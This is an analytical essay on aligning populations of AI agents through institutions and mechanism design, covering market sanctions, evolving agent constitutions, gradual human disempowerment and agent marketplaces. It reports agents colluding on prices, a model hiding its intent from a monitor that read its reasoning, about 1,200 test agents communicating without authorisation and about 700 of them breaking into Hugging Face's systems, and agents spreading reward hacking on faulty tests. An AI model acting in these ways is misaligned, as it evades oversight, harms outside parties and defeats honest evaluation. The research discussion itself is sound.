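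Pierucci and colleagues suggest that developers could also build the effect of sanctions into training, by training new models on the behaviour of agents that have already adapted to well-designed rules. If some of those agents had adapted by avoiding detection, the new models could learn to do the same. Bergemann and colleagues cite research in which a model trained against a monitor that read its reasoning learned to hide its intent while it kept exploiting the task.

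### Sanctions in a simulated market

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested sanctions in a market with two firms and two goods. In each round, the firms chose how much of each good to produce, and producing more of a good lowered its price. Such firms can collude without communicating if each concentrates on one good and leaves the other to its rival. Each firm was an agent running on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the two firms used either the same model or different ones.

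Some markets had no rules on collusion, and in others the agents' prompts forbade it. In the rest, software looked for signs that the firms were dividing the market. It issued warnings first, then fines of 35 to 100 per cent of the round's profit, and suspended firms as a last resort. There were 90 runs of each kind:

| | No rules | Ban in the prompt | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
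| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The ban made little difference overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more under it. Sanctions reduced collusion in all six combinations of models. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, however, an instruction to avoid collusion lowered GPT-5 Mini's prices, so the effect of a ban may depend on the market or the wording.

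It is less clear how they did so. The software imposed 427 fines, almost five per run, and took some action against the agents in 81 of the 90 runs. If the threat of sanctions had deterred the agents from the start, the software would have had much less to punish. The agents also received a notice every round on their standing and how to improve it, so some of the effect may come from frequent, specific feedback rather than the fines.

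The collusion score also uses the same measures of concentration and specialisation that the software monitored. An agent that learned to stay just below the thresholds that trigger an alarm would improve its score even if it found another way to keep prices high. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might game fixed thresholds. Profits were 16 per cent lower than in markets without rules, but fines account for some of the difference, so it does not measure how much buyers gained.

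### A farming economy without an enforcer

Both versions of *Institutional AI* rely on an enforcer outside the population. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, considers a population without one, where agents make all the economic decisions and people choose only the agents' initial principles. Because nobody fines agents that drop these principles, alignment survives only if they lose out to those that keep them.

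Chassang simulated 100 farms, half growing barley and half growing hops. A farm needs a partner with the other crop to make beer, then divides its beer between humans and its own expansion. Each round, 40 farms close, and farms that invested more in expansion are more likely to fill the vacant places with new farms. Each new farm inherits its parent's constitution, a short list of written principles. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna made all the decisions.

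The constitutions also mutate. In each round, every farm has a one-in-four chance that the model will rewrite one of its principles from scratch, using only the latest results. The model then revises the whole list to add useful lessons, such as which seeds yield most. Chassang compared four starting constitutions, each of which also told farms to avoid rotten seeds:

- **Altruist:** return at least half of the beer to humans.
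- **Enforcer:** do the same, and refuse to trade with anyone who does not commit to returning at least 40 per cent.
- **Norm enforcer:** also refuse to trade with anyone who is not selective about their own partners, including by a rule like this one.
- **Pragmatic norm enforcer:** return half if the trading partner commits to sharing with humans and 30 per cent otherwise. Apply all the trading restrictions only if farms returned more than 40 per cent on average in the last round.

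The table gives average results over 100 rounds, from ten runs of each constitution:

| Starting constitution | Beer produced | Beer to humans | Humans' share | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 17,016 | 2,371 | 13.9% | 99% |
| Enforcer | 15,787 | 3,412 | 21.6% | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 13,034 | 3,472 | 26.7% | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 13,162 | 4,334 | 33.0% | 77% |

None of the constitutions lasted. In the first three groups, humans' share had fallen to about 6 per cent by the last 20 rounds. The pragmatic farms' share also fell, but it always stayed above the shares of the other two kinds of enforcer. Norm enforcers gave humans a larger share than ordinary enforcers did but hardly any more beer, because they refused so many trades.

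Few farms became purely selfish, but their commitments to humans weakened, became conditional or gave way to notes about seeds and growth. Excluding partners was meant to protect sharing with humans, but many farms were still refusing trades at the end, when little beer was reaching humans.

Chassang's mathematical model helps explain the decline. Suppose every farm follows the enforcer's constitution. A farm that keeps sharing but stops checking its partners loses nothing, because nobody checks whom it trades with. As such farms spread, selfish ones can find partners. Adding a rule against trading with farms that don't check doesn't solve the problem, because farms could stop enforcing that rule without losing anything. The norm enforcers' rule avoids this because it also requires partners to have a similar rule.

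A few selfish farms cannot invade a population of norm enforcers, because they can trade only with each other, but a larger group can. If enforcers give away half their beer and a fraction *u* of farms is selfish, an enforcer can expect to invest ½(1 − *u*) in expansion and a selfish farm *u*. The two are equal when *u* is one third. Above that, the selfish farms grow faster, so they need to reach only a third of the population to take over, while enforcers need two thirds to recover. When mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions, the enforcers' long-run share of the population is

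*(1 − s)ᴺ⁻¹ / [1 + (1 − s)ᴺ⁻¹]*

where *s* is the share of beer they give away and *N* is the number of farms. With *s* = ½ and only ten farms, this is about 0.2 per cent.

Pragmatic farms in this model share only when they are in a large majority, and otherwise behave selfishly. If they would give away half their beer, that majority must be at least two thirds. Chassang proves that, when mutations are rare, a population of pragmatic and selfish farms spends at least half its time with every farm pragmatic. That is far better than 0.2 per cent, but humans could still get nothing for long periods, and people who depended on the agents might not survive the first one.

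The results also depend on farms being able to read each other's constitutions, and on production staying spread among many agents. Chassang regards both as strong assumptions. The rates of replacement and mutation were set high to save computing costs, so the 100 rounds do not correspond to any number of years. The pragmatic farms' lead in total beer for humans is only borderline statistically significant (p about 0.05).

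There is some evidence from real agents that behaviour can spread through a population, although these agents did not reproduce as the farms do. Törnberg describes an incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal security tests found an unauthorised way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chassang notes that later agents picked up both techniques and mistaken beliefs from a shared message board. One agent reasoned that the attack was outside its task, but added, "peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused, calling the attack "clearly unethical".

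### Equal budgets and shared missions

Agents can also come into conflict because their users want different things. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) imagine two assistants trying to book the same holiday accommodation. One could give way in return for credits, then spend them later on something that matters more to its user. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, propose markets in which such trades would be routine.

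One proposal for making these markets fair adapts an auction devised by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user gets the same number of credits, and their agents bid for shared resources such as computing time or access to data. The result passes Dworkin's "envy test" if no user would prefer another's purchases and leftover credits to their own. Equal budgets make this plausible because, if everyone faces the same prices, any user could have bought what another user bought.

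The argument assumes that agents bid well and know what their users want, but the agents in Anthropic's trading experiments often knew too little about their users. Tomašev and colleagues also offer a version of the test that a market passes if no agent would prefer another user's purchases. A market could pass this version even if its users envied each other. They concede that stronger agents may bid more effectively even with equal budgets, and that people without agents would need another way to have their preferences counted.

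One proposal for goals that people share is "mission economies", which would use market incentives to direct many agents towards a large public problem. Every agent that contributed to a result would earn credit, so if one agent answered a question with help from three others, all four would share it. Such a market would still need someone to choose the mission and a way to tell useful contributions from ones that merely look useful.

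Tomašev and colleagues also worry about how closely agents' markets are tied to the human economy. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse usually blamed on automated trading. A separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money, might contain a similar crash. But no single company or government decides how closely the two economies are connected, so limiting the connection would require cooperation.

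The known limits on bargaining would still apply to better agents. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), a research agenda, applies Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem to negotiations over energy-saving renovations. The designer has to give up some efficiency, make participation compulsory or pay a subsidy.

### Seven principles for agents' institutions

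Törnberg does not propose a single mechanism, but draws seven principles from research on how people manage shared resources, produce knowledge and run organisations. The example throughout is a scientific journal whose authors, reviewers and editors are AI agents:

| Principle | In the journal | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Those who benefit contribute | Operators earn the right to submit papers by reviewing others | Superficial reviews or exchanges of favours |
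| Authority is accountable and open to challenge | Editors keep their role by performing well, and authors can appeal | Editors work for good ratings, and established ones gather power |
| Conflicting tasks stay separate | One decision on whether a paper is sound, another on how much attention it deserves | The separate parts may coordinate badly |
| Judgements are diverse and independent | Reviewers use different models and write their reviews before seeing the others' | Different models may still share errors |
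| Criticism leads to correction | Agents earn rewards for replications and well-founded challenges | Pointless or strategic challenges |
| People set the aims and agents choose the methods | People fund research goals, and agents try competing approaches | Agents pursue whatever is easiest to measure |
| Rules change in the light of experience | Researchers compare rules and revise them | Agents develop informal habits that get round the rules |

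Most of these principles would suit a human institution too, but some matter more for agents. For example, ten reviewers that run on the same model may all make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The principles can also conflict, as when making decisions public helps people hold agents accountable but may also help agents coordinate without permission.

Törnberg therefore treats the principles as hypotheses to test. Researchers can give similar populations of agents the same tasks and resources, change one rule and compare the results. To make such a comparison, Kagel and Roth had to recreate Newcastle's and Edinburgh's matching rules in a laboratory. An institution made of software agents could run one on itself. Törnberg has built MoltJournal, a journal for AI research agents that applies five of the principles and keeps a public log of decisions,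 but has not yet reported results. Such experiments could show whether agents keep to the goals that people set but not, Törnberg stresses, whether those goals are legitimate.

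## Whether society-level alignment meets the conditions that earlier designs needed

Chassang's farms and Törnberg's journal are small enough for one person to write all the rules, but society-level alignment concerns whole economies, cultures and states. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that these systems have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to run. AI may remove that need, even if every AI system does what its user wants.

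### How institutions could stop needing people

People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think that institutions' need for people is a less visible influence but matters more. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so both have reasons to look after people. In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60 per cent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. If AI did most of the work, people would lose most of that pay and much of their power as customers, unless governments redistributed the proceeds.

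A government funded by taxes from AI companies would also have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to "rentier states", which rely on oil revenue and depend less on their people. Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, but automated forces might not. Beliefs that badly damaged a community tended to disappear when that community failed, but AI systems could keep spreading such beliefs without human believers.

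In the milder version of this future, people live comfortably but decide less and less. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities. Either can happen without any AI system seeking power. Companies hand decisions to AI because their competitors do, and states because rival states do. Changes in one area also speed up changes in others, for example when companies use the profits from automation to lobby against limits on it.

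Parts of this forecast are open to dispute. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts like this one assume uninterrupted technological progress. AI has advanced quickly so far, but the forecast also requires that it replace people in almost every role and that people fail to keep their income and power by other means. Oil has not weakened every democracy. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive such a change if they are already in place.

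### Why this looks like a design problem

Competition once pushed hospitals into hiring medical students two years early, though all would have preferred to wait. Automation could work the same way. Suppose ten firms in a town sell mainly to one another's workers. A firm that replaces its staff with AI saves 6, but its former staff then spend less, which costs the ten firms 10 in lost profit, or 1 each. Each firm therefore gains 5 by automating, whatever the others do. But if all ten automate, each saves 6 and loses 10, leaving it 4 worse off, not counting the workers' losses.

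The lost profit at the other nine firms is an externality. A tax of 9 on each firm that automates would make the firm account for that cost, so it would keep its staff. The tax would have to be higher to reflect the workers' losses too.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, apply this reasoning to AI in general. Their "direct alignment" resembles intent alignment, and their "social alignment" resembles society-level alignment. If a recommendation system keeps people on a social network, as its owner wants, but also polarises politics, it is directly aligned but socially misaligned. They suggest taxing activities that society wants less of but does not want to ban.

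Such a tax needs somebody who can measure the harm and a government willing and able to collect the tax. The designers of the doctors' match and the spectrum auctions could take a working government for granted, but if the forecast is right, AI may change the government too.

### Who sets the goal

Congress set the goals of the FCC's auctions, and school boards chose their own priorities. No comparable body speaks for a whole society, let alone for humanity, and combining everyone's preferences may not produce a consistent goal. Suppose one voter ranks three policies A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

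Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that this problem is not limited to majority voting. With three or more options, a dictatorship is the only rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and compares any two options only by how people rank those two.

Korinek and Balwit respond by requiring only partial agreement. People may agree that A is better than both B and C without agreeing on how B compares with C. An AI system is then socially aligned if it never picks B or C when it could have picked A. Agreement shrinks as the group grows, but they think nearly everyone might agree that AI should not cause human extinction, and that nobody should build AI that displaces all human labour without first ensuring people have enough to live on.

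A partial goal of this kind works as a limit, much like the FCC's cap on interference between television stations. It can rule out the worst outcomes, but a designer cannot use it to decide how much human influence over areas such as investment or news to give up for faster growth. Most real decisions about AI involve trade-offs like this.

### Whether preferences are the right thing to count

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) object to any use of preferences. They want to align AI systems and the institutions around them at the same time, and argue that the usual models of what people value leave out too much for this. A preference ranking records that someone chose A over B but not why. An hour of scrolling therefore looks the same whether the person enjoyed it or could not stop, and a dispute about free speech looks like a difference in taste.

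More of the information about what people want is lost as it passes between institutions. In one example, a person's wish for meaningful connection becomes "engagement" in a recommendation system, then daily active users for the company, then quarterly revenue in the market. Each institution may do well by its own measure while the person gets less of what they wanted.

Edelman and colleagues list kidney exchange and school choice as examples of the preference-based approach. The Full Stack Alignment Task Force, a related group, considers the standard toolkit, including mechanism design, inadequate for redesigning institutions. They propose "thick" models, which would record what people value, why they value it, and how it relates to the norms they share. For example, an AI assistant might work out that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life.

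The criticism is weak for kidney exchange, because we don't need a theory of value to understand why a patient wants a compatible kidney. It is stronger for school choice, where San Francisco satisfied families' rankings but missed its goal of reducing segregation. It is strongest for culture and politics, where AI could influence what people want. But Edelman and colleagues concede that their alternative is still mostly theoretical and has few working examples. For example, nobody yet knows how to run a school admissions system on thick values instead of the rankings that districts can already collect.

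### Who has authority over the rules

Kulveit and colleagues discuss several rules that might protect human influence. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what AI systems may own, and tax AI revenue to support people and pay for their continued participation. Each rule would reduce the wealth AI could produce, and the larger the reduction, the more companies would gain by getting around the rule. Countries face the same incentive. If only some limit AI, the strongest economies may be those whose people have the least influence.

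The European Union has some of the necessary authority. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined at most €3 billion, which may be less than it gains by breaking a rule, though losing the European market could cost it much more.

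These powers apply to models and the companies that provide them. They do not let the Commission decide how many workers a company replaces or how far a minister relies on an AI adviser, and they do not stop other countries from setting looser rules.

Authorities also have to choose whom to regulate. Society has traditionally imposed rules on the people and organisations that operate AI, and Korinek and Balwit argue for adding rules that apply directly to AI systems, because an operator may ignore its duties or fail to control its system. Rules of this kind can also be easier to enforce, since an inspector can test a lending algorithm for bias more easily than the separate decisions of many loan officers.

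### Whether anyone can count and identify the agents

The doctors' match has a known set of participants, whereas an AI agent may escape a sanction by returning under another name. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, suggests adapting existing online tools. Trusted organisations already issue certificates that prove a website's identity, and could do the same for agents. Registries could record who trained an agent and whether it has complied with the rules, and past trading partners could warn others about it through ratings.

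Today's certificates prove identity but do not guarantee behaviour. A certificate for an agent would also have to show that the running system is the one the organisation tested. That seems achievable in a marketplace that can turn away agents without one.

A registry of agents would not cover all of AI's influence. In the future Kulveit and colleagues describe, politicians still formally make decisions but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean. The registry would not record the effect of that advice, and nobody can list every decision that an AI system has shaped in the way that an auction designer can list every bid.

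### Whether preferences stay fixed

Mechanism design usually takes participants' preferences as given. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that AI agents' behaviour can depend heavily on what they see other agents do. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which correct code failed one faulty test. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. An honest agent could accept the failure or report the fault.

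Seven per cent of the agents that worked alone cheated. Others worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' code, which showed what the tests had accepted. Their cheating rate was 4 per cent when the record held only honest work and 94 per cent when it included an accepted cheat. An AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but even a rejected cheat shows other agents how to pass the test. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 59 went on to cheat.

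Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted agent first cheated to 30 per cent three rounds later. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share in that later round was only 12 per cent. Warnings worked much less well once the record had accepted a cheat, and in one experiment 82 per cent of agents still cheated after reading a warning.

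The effect had limits. All 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem. In another experiment, fresh agents took over with only a predecessor's notes. They cheated 39 per cent of the time if the predecessor had seen an accepted cheat and 32 per cent if it had not. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so the results do not show how often cheating would start or spread in other work.

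The models were not trained during the experiments, so one could say that the agents' preferences stayed the same and included a preference for doing what the group accepts. But a designer would then need to know how each agent reacts to everything the agents around it might do, and tests on single agents cannot show that.

Pierucci and colleagues, who proposed sanctions for AI agents, would reply that an agent's inner preferences matter less if the rules make good behaviour its best choice in every situation. They cite evidence that larger models have more coherent preferences, which should make their responses to incentives easier to predict. Vaid's results don't refute this, because a rejection was only a label in a record and carried no fine or suspension. The results do suggest that if a monitor wrongly accepts one cheat, many agents can learn that cheating is allowed. Pierucci and colleagues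 present their rules as an addition to training, not a replacement for it.

People's preferences may be no more stable. Kulveit and colleagues point out that culture shapes what people want, and they expect AI to write, select and recommend a growing share of it. A mechanism judged only by whether it satisfies preferences could then succeed by changing them.

### Norms and institutions in place of complete rules

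The Knight First Amendment Institute essay takes a different approach to agents that respond to those around them, building on a theory by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and the political scientist Barry Weingast. In their account, a society keeps order because its members punish behaviour that a shared institution has classified as wrong. The institution may be a court, a council or just common opinion. Punishment includes criticism and refusing to do business, and most of it comes from ordinary people rather than the state.

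*Alignment is social*, the abstract of a talk at the machine learning conference ICML, makes the same point about human societies. They align people's behaviour through such shared judgements rather than by giving everyone the same preferences.

On this view, written rules can never be enough, because nobody can foresee every case. Suppose a shop's AI agent chooses suppliers by price, quality and reliability. A local politician then sends a message urging the shop to drop a supplier who opposed the politician's re-election. The agent's instructions don't cover this. A human buyer would have some idea of how customers, courts and other businesses would react to each choice. The essay calls this ability normative competence and argues that AI agents need it too.

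Agents would also need a way to ask about unclear cases. The essay proposes "Model Specification Institutions", in which citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries would decide what counts as acceptable behaviour, publish standards and collect examples for training. An agent could send a question and get an answer from a human jury, or a prediction of the jury's decision. Democratic procedures would determine who sits on these bodies, so that AI companies could not choose the members.

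The essay also proposes that agents help enforce the law by refusing to deal with those who break it. Otherwise, dishonest businesses would have less to fear as agents replace human buyers and sellers. In Vaid's experiments, a warning from an honest agent often stopped others from cheating, which gives this idea some support. The experiments also show the danger, since agents followed an automated test that had approved the wrong thing. In Chassang's simulation, farms that started out refusing selfish partners gradually lost their commitment to humans. Nobody has yet tested whether agents would keep following standards set by human juries when doing so lost them business.

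### Whether people can opt out

A kidney patient who refuses a swap is no worse off than before the clearinghouse offered it, so consent is good evidence that the swap helps. Consent to using AI may be weaker evidence that it helps, because adoption by some people changes life for those who don't adopt it. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to needing a lawyer in court. People may be unable to take part in some areas of culture, business or government without an AI system to act for them.

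Suppose running a shop without an AI assistant is worth 10 to its owner when no other shop has one, but only 4 when all the others do. If every shop has one, running a shop is worth 6. An owner whose rivals all have assistants is better off getting one, so the participation constraint holds. Yet when every owner joins voluntarily, each gets 6 instead of the 10 they would get if no shop had an assistant.

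In other cases AI could raise the figure well above 10, and nobody would object. The example shows only that a designer cannot tell good cases from bad ones by counting how many people sign up. A real right to opt out would have to protect the value of staying out, such as by requiring banks and public offices to keep dealing with people directly. This protection costs money, so a business that provided it alone would be at a disadvantage against competitors that did not.

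### Whether anyone can measure the result

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's and AI's shares of the economy, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, how much popular culture people still create, and how complex laws have become. Each would help, but none measures human influence directly. For example, laws may be complex because AI has started to write them, but human lawyers write complex laws too.

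Ordinary economic statistics could mislead researchers, because in the milder version of disempowerment output grows quickly and people are richer than before. Researchers would have to distinguish AI that helps people make decisions from AI that makes decisions for them, which Kulveit and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. The same software can do either, depending on whether its user still thinks about the answer.

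Korinek and Balwit propose impact assessments for particular AI projects, modelled on those that governments require before anyone builds an airport or a pipeline. These assessments would catch large, direct harms better than small losses of influence spread over thousands of projects that each look harmless.

Designers also need time to correct mistakes. A bad rule in an annual match does limited damage before somebody can change it, but California acted too late in its electricity market despite having excellent data on it. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a loss of human influence could become irreversible, because the people who noticed it might no longer have the power to correct it.

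### Whether people keep control of the rule-makers

The medical students who rejected the first matching procedure had leverage because hospitals had almost twice as many jobs as there were students. If hospitals had not needed young doctors, the boycott would have achieved little. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people in general could lose this kind of leverage over the institutions that write the rules.

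Some remedies could make the problem worse. If AI replaces most workers, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would solve the economic problem, but citizens would rely on the state for their living, and the state would no longer need their taxes. The government would become responsible for keeping the economy aligned just as citizens lost one of their main sources of influence over the government. Similarly, a state with the power to protect people from manipulative AI content would also have power over what they read and believe.

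Votes are a partial answer because people don't need to be economically useful to have one. Pensioners have plenty of political influence in most democracies without working, and San Francisco's parents got rid of an assignment system they disliked without going on strike. But an election result takes effect only if officials, judges and soldiers act on it, and AI may take over some of their work. When Hurwicz asked who would guard the guardians, he could assume that the guardians were people. Whether laws could preserve this human check, for example by reserving certain posts for people, is a question for constitutional lawyers as much as for economists.

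### Doubts about designing a civilisation

Kulveit and colleagues admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. They call for research on "ecosystem alignment", or how to preserve human values and influence in systems that combine people and AI.

Some alignment researchers doubt that redesigning a civilisation's incentives is sensible. They see it as clumsier than training AI systems well, and do not expect governments and companies to agree on such large changes before the danger is obvious. Supporters reply that training and incentives can each make up for some of the other's failures. One proposal is to wait for early, closely supervised AI systems to help work out better institutions. That might speed up the research, but it would also give AI a large part in writing the rules meant to preserve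 human influence.

A deeper objection is that a free society has no single designer. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes democracy as the product of millions of people who respond to one another and revise their rules, and doubts that anyone could write down its values once and for all. This is a stronger argument against a master plan for society than against better rules for particular parts of it, such as those Roth and Milgrom designed within medicine and telecommunications.

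### The parts that look designable now

Computing power is a good candidate. *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026) describes a market that Google uses to share several hundred thousand AI chips among its teams. Planners used to assign chips for three or six months at a time, although supply and demand could change within hours. Now senior administrators weight each business unit by its importance to the company, and each unit divides credits among its teams.

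Software bids on the teams' behalf. About once a minute, the market sets the price of each type of chip so that demand equals supply. Teams whose work can wait have a reason to run it when chips are cheap, or to use an older type that fewer people want. In a simplified model with one type of chip, Sivan and colleagues prove that the result is Pareto efficient and approximately fair, meaning that it comes close to giving the worst-served teams as much as possible.

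They also stress that credits, unlike chips, are not zero-sum, because an administrator can create more for one team without taking any from another. This makes priorities easier to change, but the supply of chips is still limited, so extra credits for one team raise the price for everyone else.

Google's market meets almost every condition that the earlier designs relied on. One company sets the goal, knows all the participants, enforces the outcome and sees the results within minutes. Other projects are similar, such as a marketplace that would pay publishers for information used in AI answers. Both were on the programme of an October 2026 meeting of market designers, which Roth posted on his blog. Marketplaces where agents trade for their users could also work if the operator checks who is behind each agent and can exclude those that cheat.

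The conditions become harder to meet as the system gets larger:

| | Who sets the goal? | Who can enforce the rules? | Are the participants known? | Can anyone measure the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips within one company | Its managers | Its managers | Yes | Yes |
| A marketplace for AI agents | Its operator, within the law | Its operator | Yes, if the operator checks | Mostly |
| A national economy | Voters and politicians, who disagree | The government, within its borders | Partly | Output yes, human influence hardly |
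| A culture | Nobody | Hardly anyone in a free society | No | Only crudely |

Success in the first two rows would not amount to success in the others. Google's market serves Google's priorities, and neither its prices nor its credits reflect how the resulting AI systems affect people elsewhere. If the market helps Google train better systems with the same chips, it could speed up the replacement of human workers. A government could try to correct this with a tax on computing power, which would be fairly easy to collect because large data centres are hard to hide. It would still have to decide how much human influence is worth, and other governments would have to not attract the data centres with a lower rate.
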